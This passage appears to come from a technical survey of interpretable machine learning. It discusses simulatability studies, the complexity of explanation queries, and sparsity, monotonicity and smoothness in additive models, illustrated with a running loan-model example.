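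*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compared types of model rather than presentations. Participants received a representation of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a neural network, and were asked to work out its output for a given input (forward simulation) and for an altered version of that input (which the study calls a "what if" task). The study found strong evidence that people could do the forward task with all three types. For the "what if" task, it found strong evidence for trees and logistic regression, but not for neural networks.

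This is probably because a change to one feature alters only one term in a logistic regression, while in a neural network it can affect every unit in the following layers, so people have to redo most of the calculation and may make a mistake. The result for networks doesn't prove that people can't do the task, and all of the results depend on how the experimenters laid out the models. But the study does show that forward simulation alone is a lenient test, since a neural network passes it if the network is small enough to work through by hand.

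Neither study included an additive model with curves. Logistic regression is the closest model they tested, and its success on both tasks suggests that people could handle an additive model with a few simple curves. Readers can take a contribution directly from a plot, whereas they have to multiply a weight by the feature's value. But eight curves contain far more information than eight weights, and eight weights were already too many for the apartment buyers.

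### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

Some questions about an additive model are difficult even for a computer. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, set out to test the assumption that explanations of additive models must be easy to compute because the models are interpretable. They mostly consider yes-or-no decisions, in which the model answers yes if the sum of contributions is at least zero. In the loan example, this corresponds to predicting default when the probability is 0.5 or more. They study these queries:

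- *Sufficient reason*: does fixing a given set of features at the applicant's values guarantee the same decision, whatever values the other features take? A *minimum* sufficient reason is the smallest set that does so.
- *Minimum change required*: what is the smallest set of features that could reverse the decision if their values changed?
- *Feature redundancy*: is there a feature that can never affect any decision?
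- *Counting completions*: if some features stay fixed, what share of the possible values for the others leaves the decision unchanged?
- *SHAP*: how much credit does each feature get for the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known?

The loan model is small enough to find a minimum sufficient reason by hand. The applicant's sum is −0.6, so the model predicts that she will repay, with a margin of 0.6. For each feature, the officer needs to know how far the contribution could rise if the feature took its worst possible value. Suppose these are the figures:

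| Feature | Contribution now | Highest point of the curve | Possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.6 | +1.0 | 0.4 |
| Debt ratio | +0.9 | +1.5 | 0.6 |
| Age | −0.1 | +0.3 | 0.4 |

If all three features were free, the sum could rise by 1.4, enough to change the decision. The officer first fixes debt ratio, the feature with the largest possible rise. Income and age could still add 0.8 between them, which is more than the margin, so she also fixes income. Now only age is free, and the sum can rise no higher than −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the decision cannot change. Debt ratio and income together are therefore a minimum sufficient reason. Debt ratio and age are another, but income and age are not, because debt ratio alone could bring the sum up to exactly zero. For the same reason, the minimum change required is one feature, debt ratio.

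This greedy method always finds a smallest set. Fixing the features with the largest possible rises reduces the total possible rise at least as much as fixing any other set of the same size, so if those features aren't enough, no other set of that size is. With fifty features there are about 10^15 possible sets, but the computer only has to sort the features and add them to the set one at a time.

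The method works as long as the computer can find the highest and lowest points of each curve. Whether it can do so quickly depends on the kind of input and how the curves are built. The table gives Bassan and colleagues' conclusions. "Fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the model's size. "Slow" means that, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no method is fast for every model of that type.

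| Inputs | Curves | Sufficient reasons | Minimum change | Redundancy | Counting; SHAP for decisions | SHAP for quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short list of values | any | fast | fast | slow | slow | fast |
| Whole numbers in a large range | splines | fast | fast | slow | slow | fast |
| Continuous | splines | fast | fast | fast | slow | fast |
| Large range or continuous | NAMs, EBMs | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow |

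If a feature has only a few possible values, the computer can try them all, whatever the type of curve. A continuous feature has infinitely many values, but the extremes of a spline are still easy to find. A cubic spline consists of polynomial pieces, and the extremes of each piece lie either at its ends or where its slope is zero, which can be found by solving a quadratic equation.

Deep neural networks are harder because each layer can fold its input again, which can double the number of straight segments in a NAM's curve. Twenty layers could produce about a million segments, and the computer has no general shortcut for finding the highest. But a network with a single hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units has at most 1,025 segments, which a computer can check one by one.

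The result for EBMs appears to be mistaken. In their proof, Bassan and colleagues build trees that test whether a feature's value is at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and they treat each answer as one binary digit. But 8, which is 1000 in binary, is also at least 4 and at least 2, even though its digits for 4 and 2 are zero. The task also looks easy, because an EBM's curve has at most one more step than its trees have cuts, so a computer can list the steps and pick out the highest and lowest. The EBM entries for sufficient reasons and minimum change should therefore probably be "fast", as should the entry for SHAP for quantities if the inputs have a simple distribution such as the uniform one.

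In practice the distinction matters even less. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* notes that modellers usually divide each continuous feature into bins before fitting. This turns every curve into a lookup table. Bassan and colleagues themselves recommend binning to make slow queries fast.

A feature is redundant if its contribution never changes a decision. With continuous inputs and splines, the sum of the other contributions can come arbitrarily close to zero, unless the model gives everyone the same decision. Any curve that isn't flat can then change the decision in some case, so a computer only has to check whether the curve is flat. With discrete inputs, the possible sums have gaps between them, so a curve that isn't flat may still never change a decision. Ruling this out can require searching an enormous number of combinations.

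SHAP values are easy to compute when an additive model's output is a quantity, but hard to compute when it is a decision. For a quantity, a feature's SHAP value is its contribution minus its average contribution, provided the features are independent. In a centred model that average is zero, so the SHAP value is the number on the plot, such as the applicant's +0.9 for debt ratio on the log-odds scale. This no longer holds for a yes-or-no decision, because whether +0.9 changes the decision depends on all the other contributions.

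Rounding can make SHAP on decisions and the counting of completions easier to compute. Suppose fifty contributions lie between −5 and +5 and the bank rounds them to one decimal place. Their sum can then take only 5,001 values. A program can go through the features in turn, counting the combinations that give each sum, which is quick when each feature has few possible values.

Bassan and colleagues also compare NAMs and EBMs with ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles, for which all of these queries are slow to compute. When each feature has a short list of values, the additive form makes sufficient reasons, minimum change and SHAP for predicted quantities fast to compute. This partly supports the idea that additive models are easier to explain, though the advantage comes from treating each curve separately and does not require anyone to look at the curves.

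### What a hard query means for a reader

A query is classed as slow by how its worst-case running time grows with the size of the model, so it may still be trivial for a particular model. The officer can find the highest points of the debt, income and age curves by eye, whether they came from splines or neural networks. The hardness result for NAMs also relies on very unusual curves. A curve with a million segments that zigzag up and down would look like a solid band on a plot, and a sensible reader would reject the model on that basis alone.

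A query that a computer answers quickly may be far too hard for a person. Computers calculate the predictions of additive models and deep neural networks quickly, so all of them would be simulatable if the standard were speed on a computer. For the fifty-curve loan model, a computer can find a minimum sufficient reason almost instantly, while the officer needs a good deal of patience just to reproduce the prediction.

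Computational hardness matters to people when they need an exact answer about a large model. If no program can always quickly count how many combinations of the other 49 features would leave an applicant's decision unchanged, we shouldn't expect the officer to do it from the plots. But she may not need an exact count. By drawing 10,000 random combinations, a program could usually estimate the share that leave the decision unchanged to within one percentage point.

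The fast queries could also make up for some of what people lose when a model is too big to simulate. If software reports that four features settle an applicant's decision regardless of the other 46, the officer can study those four plots closely, although she has to take the claim about the rest on trust. Sometimes the list will be much longer, because a sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values of the remaining features, including those no real applicant has. In a model with many curves, that may require fixing most of the features.

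## Sparsity

A sparse model uses few components, which can be features, interactions or parameters. *Feature sparsity* means that a model uses few features, so an additive model has few curves. *Interaction sparsity* means that it has few pairwise terms, and so few heat maps. *Parameter sparsity* means that few of the numbers adjusted in training differ from zero. In a linear regression, feature and parameter sparsity amount to the same thing, because each feature has one weight. In an additive model, they can differ greatly. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, trained NAMs in which each curve came from a network with 6,721 parameters. A loan model with three such curves would have about 20,000 parameters, but the loan officer would need to read only three plots.

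Interactions can get out of hand much faster than features. The bank's fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and 700 features form about 245,000.

### Penalties that remove whole curves

The lasso, a standard method for sparse linear regression, adds a penalty of λ Σ |βj| to the squared error, where the βj are the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, extend this to curves. They measure the size of a curve by the root mean square of its contributions, and minimise

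½ E[(Y − Σ fj(Xj))²] + λ Σ √E[fj(Xj)²]

This λ controls how many curves survive, whereas the λ in a spline fit controls how much they bend. The fitting procedure goes through the features repeatedly and takes five steps for each:

1. Subtract the contributions of all the other curves from the observed outcomes. The remainder is the residual.
2. Smooth the residual against the feature, which gives a provisional curve.
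3. Compute the size s of the provisional curve.
4. Multiply the curve by 1 − λ/s, or by zero if s is smaller than λ.
5. Centre the curve.

Step 4 selects which curves to keep. Suppose λ is 0.2, the provisional debt curve has size 0.8 and the provisional curve for years at the current address has size 0.15. Step 4 multiplies the debt curve by 0.75 and sets the address curve to zero. It can set curves to zero because the penalty uses a square root. With a penalty on the plain mean square, step 4 would divide every curve by 1 + 2λ, or 1.4, and no curve would reach zero.

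The debt curve stays in the model, but the penalty makes it a quarter flatter than the data suggest, so its plot understates the effect of debt. A modeller can correct this by refitting the remaining curves without the penalty.

Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of keeping exactly the right curves approaches one as the data grow, even when features outnumber cases. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) applies a similar penalty to NAMs. It groups the weights by feature network and penalises the length of each group's weight vector, so all the weights in a network go to zero together. An ordinary lasso on the individual weights could set some weights in every network to zero without removing any curve, which would give parameter sparsity but no feature sparsity.

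Penalties can also target interactions. *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) describes a penalty with two parts, one that applies to every term and one that applies only to interactions, so an interaction has to improve the fit more than a curve does to stay in the model. *SelectPFN* (2026) points out that sparse additive models with no interaction terms can't detect a feature that matters only through an interaction with another.

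### Pruning and the heredity rule

Yang and colleagues rank GAMI-Net's fitted curves by the variance of their contributions. Starting from the intercept alone, they add the curves back one at a time in that order and record the error on held-out data at each step. They keep the smallest number of curves whose error is within 1 per cent of the lowest and prune the rest. Suppose the errors with zero to five curves are 0.500, 0.430, 0.412, 0.403, 0.400 and 0.401. The lowest error is 0.400, which makes the cut-off 0.404, so GAMI-Net keeps three curves even though a fourth would reduce the error slightly.

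GAMI-Net considers an interaction only if at least one of the two features has kept its own curve. Statisticians call this rule *weak heredity*, while *strong heredity* requires both features to have kept theirs. If six of the bank's fifty curves survive, weak heredity cuts the candidate pairs from 1,225 to 279, and strong heredity would cut them to 15. Yang and colleagues also argue that weak heredity makes the model's structure easier to interpret, and they cite a meta-analysis of published experiments in which real effects tended to follow the rule.

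In a test on artificial data with 100 features, of which six mattered, GAMI-Net kept the correct six curves and two interactions when given 10,000 cases. The EBM, which had no pruning step, kept all 100 curves and the 20 interactions the researchers had specified. The real effects made up only about 80 per cent of the EBM's total importance. Dropping the heredity rule did not significantly change GAMI-Net's accuracy.

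But this test favored the rule, because all the interacting features also had average effects of their own. Suppose defaults rise when a loan's repayment schedule doesn't match the applicant's pay schedule, so that weekly pay with monthly repayments is risky, and so is monthly pay with weekly repayments. If all four combinations are equally common, neither schedule has any effect on average and both curves are flat. GAMI-Net would drop both curves and never consider the pair, although a heat map would show the pattern clearly.

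Pruning also doesn't guarantee a small model. On the bicycle-rental data, GAMI-Net kept 9 of the 12 curves and all 20 candidate interactions. The procedure removes terms that barely improve accuracy, regardless of how many plots a person can read.

### Selecting features during training

Starting with a network for every feature becomes slow when there are thousands of features. Kishimoto and colleagues instead fix the number of curves in advance and use training to decide which feature each curve gets. Each curve has one selection weight per feature, and its weights add up to 1. At first, the curve's input is a mixture of features. Over the first 4,000 training steps, a temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, which concentrates the weights on one feature. The curve then keeps that feature for the rest of training.

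They tested the method on six datasets with 561 to 5,000 features. One consists of small pictures of clothes, with 784 pixels as the features. A full NAM classified 86.3 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the new method 86.0 per cent with 500 curves and 82.0 per cent with 50. When the researchers instead chose the 50 pixels before training, according to how informative each one was about the label, accuracy was only 57 per cent. This is probably because the most informative pixels are often neighbours that carry much the same information. Choosing features beforehand worked better than the new method on one of the six datasets. Going from 500 curves to 50 reduced accuracy on all six, but 500 curves are still far too many for anyone to read.

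*SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) also removes the limit on how many features a term may combine. Its model adds up many small units, each with its own weights on the features. A falling temperature again concentrates the weights, and after training the procedure sets weights of 0.01 or less to zero and merges units that use the same features. A further set of weights, shared by all units, steers them towards the same relevant features. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, most of them useless, SCAN scored 0.656 with a fixed temperature, 0.785 with a falling one and 0.895 when the shared weights were added, where 1 is perfect. An EBM scored 0.818. SCAN's advantage probably comes partly from terms with three or more features, which can't be plotted as a curve or a heat map, so the model may be sparse and still hard to read.

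Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, select a few interactions to include in an EBM. They fit TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, and estimate which features interact in each of its predictions. The combinations that appear most often become terms in the EBM. They compared nine selection methods on 79 small datasets, allowing one to eight interactions. On regression tasks, their method had an average rank of 3.52, against 4.64 for the standard search in the EBM software. The choice of interactions mattered less as more were allowed.

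### What very sparse models can miss

All these methods treat sparsity as an advantage. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that sparsity can be dangerous when people use a model to learn about the data. They compared nine ways of fitting an additive model on ten classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice, with 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 features.

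Their most useful comparison is between two versions of the EBM. The ordinary version adds trees to each feature in turn. The other, EBM-BF (for "best first"), always adds the next tree to whichever feature reduces the error most, so it tends to rely on a few strong features. They also turned XGBoost, a popular tree-boosting program, into an additive model by limiting each tree to a single split. They used a greedy version (XGB) and a version that gives each tree one random feature to use (XGB-L2). FLAM penalises jumps between neighbouring values of a feature, so its curves are fairly flat. The other models were splines, logistic regression and two variants of logistic regression on binned features.

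To measure sparsity, Chang and colleagues start with a fitted model's intercept and add back its curves one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most. They rescale the error so that it starts at 100 and ends at 0, then average it over the steps. The result, *feature density*, is near 0 if one or two curves account for nearly all of the error reduction and near 50 if every curve contributes equally. A model can therefore include every feature and still score as sparse.

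They also measured *data fidelity*, or how well a model captures the real patterns in the data. Nobody knows the true curves for real data, so they made semi-synthetic datasets. They kept the real features, fitted an additive model, used it to generate new outcomes, and checked how closely each method recovered that model's curves. They did this with five generators on each of six datasets, scaled the results from 0 (worst method) to 100 (best), and took each method's lowest score across the generators. The table shows averages across datasets. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 100 is perfect.

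| Method | Accuracy | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 86.6 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| EBM-BF | 86.2 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| XGB | 86.6 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| XGB-L2 | 86.5 | 21.7 | not reported |
| Splines | 86.5 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| FLAM | 86.4 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The accuracies are so close that they give little reason to prefer one method, but the curves can differ greatly. On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, EBM-BF showed little or no effect of race on predicted reoffending, while the ordinary EBM showed a much larger effect.

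The sparse version also did worse for some small groups. Chang and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher when predicted probabilities are further from what happened. On the Florida data, EBM-BF's loss was 0.5 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and the same for white defendants, but 6.5 per cent higher for Asian defendants. Removing race from the ordinary EBM had a similar effect, raising the loss by 0.1 per cent overall and 6.1 per cent for Asian defendants. On census data used to predict income, EBM-BF's loss was 5.3 per cent higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19 per cent higher for people in the racial category "Other".

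These figures need some caution. The Florida data include only 31 Asian defendants, and EBM-BF did better than the ordinary EBM for the 11 Native Americans. The census result is more convincing because it rests on 271 people. EBM-BF made predictions for that group worse, but their loss was still 0.164, well below the 0.291 for white people.

The fidelity results are also mixed. EBM-BF recovered the true curves less well than the ordinary EBM, which is good evidence against sparsity because the two differ mainly in how they pick features. But FLAM was the second-sparsest method and had the highest fidelity. A second test, on real data, used statistical bias as a stand-in for fidelity. It measured the error that remained after averaging models trained on different random halves of the training data. XGB did best and FLAM came second.

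FLAM's weakness was that it missed small details. In data on intensive-care patients, the EBM's curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, but the curves from FLAM and the splines don't. Chang and colleagues think the dips mark thresholds at which doctors treat more aggressively, which lowers the risk of death. However, the EBM and XGB can also show jumps that aren't real. Both showed a jump at 225 even when splines generated the outcomes and the true curve was therefore smooth.

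Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based methods are the most trustworthy. They add up each method's ranks on six properties, and the EBM narrowly beats XGB, 12.5 to 13 (lower is better). One of the six is feature density, and denser models rank higher. Without it, XGB would lead, 9 to 11.5, so the EBM's first place depends on treating sparsity as a fault. Rich Caruana, a co-author, helped develop the EBM. The researchers acknowledge that they left out the small datasets on which splines might do better.

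### How one feature absorbs another

A sparse model can hide an effect when two features are correlated. Chang and colleagues give the example of a model that shows no effect of race because it has picked up the same pattern through postcodes.

Suppose a bank predicts its loss on each loan from two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant belongs to a small ethnic group, and whether she lives in a certain district. Each adds $500 to the true average loss. Of 1,000 applicants, 100 belong to the group, and 80 of those live in the district, along with 120 other people. A model with both features would correctly predict the average loss for all four combinations of them. If the bank allows only one feature, fitting will select the district, which accounts for 82 per cent of the variation that the two features explain together, against 68 per cent for group membership. The model will predict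 one average loss for applicants inside the district and another for those outside it.

| Applicants | Number | True extra loss | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members in the district | 80 | $1,000 | $700 | −$300 |
| Others in the district | 120 | $500 | $700 | +$200 |
| Group members elsewhere | 20 | $500 | $12.50 | −$487.50 |
| Others elsewhere | 780 | $0 | $12.50 | +$12.50 |

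The gap between the district and elsewhere has grown from $500 to $687.50, because the district term now captures part of the effect of group membership. The officer can't see this from the plot. It has no curve for group membership, so she may conclude that membership has nothing to do with the predictions. The average error is $337.50 for group members and $37.50 for everyone else, so the model is fairly accurate overall but poor for the small group.

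An ordinary EBM makes this less likely because it is fitted to both features in turn, so group membership gets its own curve even though the district is the stronger predictor. With many features, several can overlap at once (concurvity), and different sparse models may then predict about equally well.

### Why a short model is easier to check

The main reply is that people have to read the curves. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) argues that a model with fewer curves is more interpretable because there are fewer to communicate. An officer who has to read fifty curves may well overlook the one for group membership. Dense models also show effects that aren't real, like the EBM's curves for 94 irrelevant features in the GAMI-Net test.

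If the bank records group membership, it can also check what a short model leaves out by comparing the average error for members and non-members. The gap between $337.50 and $37.50 would be obvious. This comparison takes one table, but someone has to think of making it. A dense model is more likely to reveal a problem that nobody suspected. It therefore seems sensible to explore the data with a dense model first, then use a sparse one for decisions if its errors are acceptable for every group.

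### The cost in accuracy and training time

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* shows that models can be made sparse with very little loss of accuracy. On its 137 regression datasets, EBMs ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and a lasso on polynomial terms. The plain lasso produced much shorter equations than ordinary linear regression, with no significant difference in accuracy. On the 79 classification datasets, EBMs led slightly, and most other methods were hard to tell apart.

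Symbolic regression is an exception. Its accuracy fell relative to other methods as datasets grew, while its formulas stayed very short. More training time didn't help, which suggests that the rule for choosing a formula penalises length too heavily for the formula to capture finer patterns in large datasets.

The comparison also describes an "interpretability tax" on training time. GOSDT, which searches for the best small decision tree, produced trees with far fewer nodes than the usual method and was only slightly less accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train. Sparse models aren't always slow to train, though, and the lasso was among the fastest methods. IGANN was the slowest method timed, probably because it trains neural networks and everything ran on a single processor core without a graphics card. For a bank that refits its loan model once a year, a hundredfold increase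 may not matter much.

### Sparsity in image and language models

Sparsity is also a criterion for models that don't use tabular data. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by first scoring concepts that people can name, such as "striped wing", and sparse versions use only a few concepts per image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, found that such a model can be sparse and accurate while relying on concepts that aren't in the picture. Their Clarity score therefore combines sparsity and accuracy with precision, the share of the concepts used that are correct. In a study with human participants, the score matched people's trust more closely than standard measures did. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested parameter sparsity by training language models with most weights at zero. They then looked for the smallest part of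 each network, or circuit, that could still do a simple task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. Disabling them severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the models relied on them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones had an interpretable role, unlike in ordinary models.

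## Monotonicity and smoothness

Sparsity limits how many curves the loan officer has to read, while monotonicity and smoothness concern the shape of each curve. A curve is monotone if it never changes direction. A rising curve satisfies f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a ≤ b, and a falling curve satisfies f(a) ≥ f(b). Both may have flat stretches.

In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) require that raising the feature never lowers the whole model's prediction when the other features are held fixed at any values. In an additive model without interactions, this is the same as requiring that the feature's curve never falls, because the other features' contributions don't change.

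This equivalence fails when the model has interactions. Suppose the bank's debt curve rises by 0.5 between a low and a high debt ratio, but the heat map for debt and income falls by 0.7 over the same range at high incomes. For a high earner, more debt then lowers the sum by 0.2, even though the debt curve only rises. If the heat map fell by only 0.3, the model would be monotone, although the map alone would seem to show debt reducing risk.

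A model can also be monotone even when one of its curves is not. In *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023) fitted models that were monotone as a whole but had small dips in their single-feature curves. The simulated features were independent, so the dips came from numerical approximation. With correlated features, even the theoretical curve may change direction. To check a GA2M, the officer therefore has to add the map to the curve at each level of income.

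### Monotone curves that still give an absurd model

Sometimes experts also expect one feature to matter more than another. Chen and Ye trained an additive credit model that counts late payments of three lengths, with these contributions to the log-odds of default:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

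All three curves rise, and for any given count the longer delays add more to the risk score. A borrower with one late payment of each length gets 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If she leaves the most recent bill unpaid for another month, she has two payments in the middle category and none in the shortest, and her risk score falls to 0 + 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4 even though she is paying later.

This happens because the curves flatten, so a second late payment of one length adds less than a first late payment of another length. Chen and Ye prove that an additive model can't generally avoid this. If one more long delay must always add at least as much as one more short delay, and the curve for long delays is flat at any point, then the curve for short delays must be flat everywhere. They solve this with a single function of all three counts, which gives the two cases 3.1 and 3.2, in the right order. The officer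 would have to read this function from a set of tables.

### Why modellers want monotone curves

One reason is that a monotone curve is easy to describe. "Risk rises with debt" describes everything in the plot except its steepness. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) suggest in *MonoNet* that linear models are easy to interpret largely because people can tell at once whether the output goes up or down when an input changes. If the whole model is monotone in debt, the officer can assure an applicant, without looking at any plot, that paying off some debt won't raise her predicted risk.

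Monotonicity also makes refusals easier to explain. In GitHub's *Monotone models*, a discussion between users and developers of the EBM software, a user in a regulated industry says companies often have to give plain reasons for adverse decisions. With a U-shaped debt curve, a lender could be telling some applicants that their debt was too high and others that it was too low.

The other reason is that experts can check the direction of an effect. A credit analyst may not know how much a late payment should add to the log-odds of default, but she knows it shouldn't reduce them.

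A curve can meet one of these aims and fail the other. A debt curve that falls steadily is simple to describe but almost certainly wrong. A blood-pressure curve that shows higher risk on both sides of a healthy range makes medical sense but is not monotone, so it would count against the model under Schneider and colleagues' measure, the number of non-monotone features.

### Enforcing a direction during training

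In boosting, the training procedure can skip any cut that goes the wrong way. If an EBM's debt curve has to rise, the procedure skips cuts that would put a higher value on the left than on the right. The finished curve is a sum of upward steps, so it can't fall. According to Koklev's *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), XGBoost and LightGBM, a similar program, grow larger trees and also bound the values in the leaves.

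Hu and colleagues use XGBoost to build a monotone GA2M. They select the important pairs of features, fit a monotone XGBoost model that may combine features only in those pairs, and sort its leaves into curves and heat maps. Finally, if the curves for two features could express part of their heat map, they move that part into the curves.

Neural additive models are usually trained by small continuous adjustments, so a penalty on the slope suits them better. For a curve that should rise, Chen and Ye add

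λ ∫ max(0, −f'(x))² dx

to the training error. An upward slope costs nothing. A stretch of length 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 adds 0.02λ. They raise λ and retrain until the penalty disappears. However, they compute the integral at evenly spaced points, and they acknowledge that this doesn't certify the curve between them. *Exploring the balance between interpretability and performance* presents a more general NAM that starts from a fitted EBM and lets the user choose among several such penalties. On average, across 56 datasets and against 12 other models, no rival beat it on both accuracy and interpretability.

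A network can also be monotone by construction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU. If none of the weights is negative, raising an input can't lower the output, however many layers there are. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez keep the weights positive by replacing each weight w with e^w. Their network does this only from a middle layer onwards, so its output is monotone in features that the network has constructed, but not necessarily in the original inputs. Using positive weights throughout each small network of a NAM would make the plotted curves monotone.

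### Repairing a curve after training

The alternative is to train without constraints and then correct the curve. *Isotonic regression* finds the rising sequence closest to the original one, measured by squared differences. Suppose the debt curve has four steps with equal numbers of applicants:

0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5

The third value is lower than the second. The procedure replaces both with their average:

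0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5

If the average had been below 0.1, the pool would have included the first value too. The repair changes two values by 0.1 each, for a total squared change of 0.02. Raising the third value to 0.4 would also give a rising curve, but with a squared change of 0.04.

The EBM software weights each step by its number of cases. With 300 applicants in the second step and 100 in the third, the pooled value would be (300 × 0.4 + 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.35. Pooling doesn't change the weighted average of the whole curve, so a centred curve stays centred.

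The InterpretML documentation page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that the repair leaves heat maps unchanged, so a feature that must be monotone shouldn't appear in any interaction. By default, the repair also sets the direction from the data. If the debt curve mostly falls, the repair will make it fall throughout, which simplifies the plot but doesn't make it more plausible.

The software can impose constraints during training as well, which it couldn't when Schneider and colleagues gave every EBM the worst score for monotonicity. InterpretML generally recommends repair instead, because training can use a correlated feature to get around a constraint. Suppose the bank has unknowingly recorded the debt ratio twice, and the data favour the contributions 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5. If the bank constrains only one copy, training can produce these curves:

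| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained copy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Unconstrained copy | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The constrained plot rises, but the predictions dip exactly as before. Repair doesn't fully solve this, because unconstrained training would probably split the dip between the two copies, and correcting one would leave the other's share in place. But repair doesn't move the whole dip into a curve that nobody checks, and the modeller can compare the plots from before and after the repair.

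Several users in the GitHub discussion preferred to constrain the model during training, partly because repairing a curve afterwards changes it without letting the rest of the model adjust. Rich Caruana, one of the developers, agreed with them for cases where every feature has to be monotone. The developers also make an exception for physical systems in which the relationship is certain to be monotone.

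Modellers can also edit curves by hand. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes an interactive tool for this. When the user selects part of a curve, the tool compares the affected cases with the full training data and lists the features whose distributions differ most. A bank that flattened part of its debt curve could see, for example, that most of the affected applicants were young.

### Acceptance by experts

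Some evidence suggests that experts prefer monotone models. Pazzani and colleagues (2001), in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, ran a rule-learning program with and without monotonicity constraints on two medical datasets, one on dementia screening and one on the risk of intellectual disability. They asked experts how willing they would be to use the resulting rules in practice. On average, the experts were more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others.

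Pazzani and colleagues attribute this to consistency with existing medical knowledge. Their result therefore supports valuing monotonicity for its agreement with what experts believe more than for making a model easier to describe. The result concerns rules rather than curves, and willingness to use a model rather than understanding of it. An expert might also reject a correct rule because it surprised her.

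### What monotonicity costs in accuracy

Koklev measured how much monotonicity constraints reduce predictive performance on five credit datasets with three boosting programs. He constrained only features with a clear expected direction, not ones such as age, which often has a U-shaped effect. The table shows the average relative loss across the programs. AUC measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, and the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

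| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Constraints barely reduce performance on the two largest datasets. The Polish data are the exception, and performance there falls much more when measured by the Brier score than by the AUC. Koklev suspects that there were too many constraints for the number of companies.

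Koklev also deliberately reversed every constraint, using XGBoost. The average loss in AUC was 8.6 per cent, against 0.9 per cent with the right directions, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2 per cent. But on the Polish data, the loss with reversed constraints was only 1.6 times the loss with the supposedly correct ones. By Koklev's rule of thumb, a loss close to that from reversed constraints is a reason to reconsider the constraints, so some of the 41 directions may well be wrong.

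His models were ordinary boosted trees, but the few results for additive models look similar. Chen and Ye's NAM had an AUC of 79.8 per cent on Give Me Some Credit without constraints and 80.0 per cent with them. On data about reoffending, its AUC was 71.8 per cent without constraints and 71.7 per cent with them. In a simulation where every true curve rose, Hu and colleagues' monotone model had an error of 1.984, and an EBM had an error of 1.985.

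A correct monotonicity constraint can improve accuracy when there is little data. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2012) explains that knowing the direction of a feature's effect rules out many of the functions that training could otherwise select.

### Measuring and penalising smoothness

A smooth curve has no jumps or rapid wiggles. Smoothness is separate from monotonicity, since a U-shaped curve can be perfectly smooth and a staircase can rise all the way. Instead of the integral in the usual spline penalty, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, write out a roughness penalty based on the coefficients θ, which set the curve's height at successive points:

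Σ (θ(k+2) − 2θ(k+1) + θ(k))²

Each term compares one change in height with the next. For evenly spaced heights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the two differences between successive changes are −0.5 and 0.5, so the roughness is 0.5. Isotonic repair lowers it to 0.08. A single step, such as 0, 0, 0.4, 0.4, has a roughness of 0.32 whether the step is noise or a real threshold.

EBMs are smoothed differently. According to InterpretML, training now begins by default with 500 heavily restrained rounds that set the basic shape of the curves. The software also averages 16 models trained on different samples of the data, which evens out steps that appear in only a few of them.

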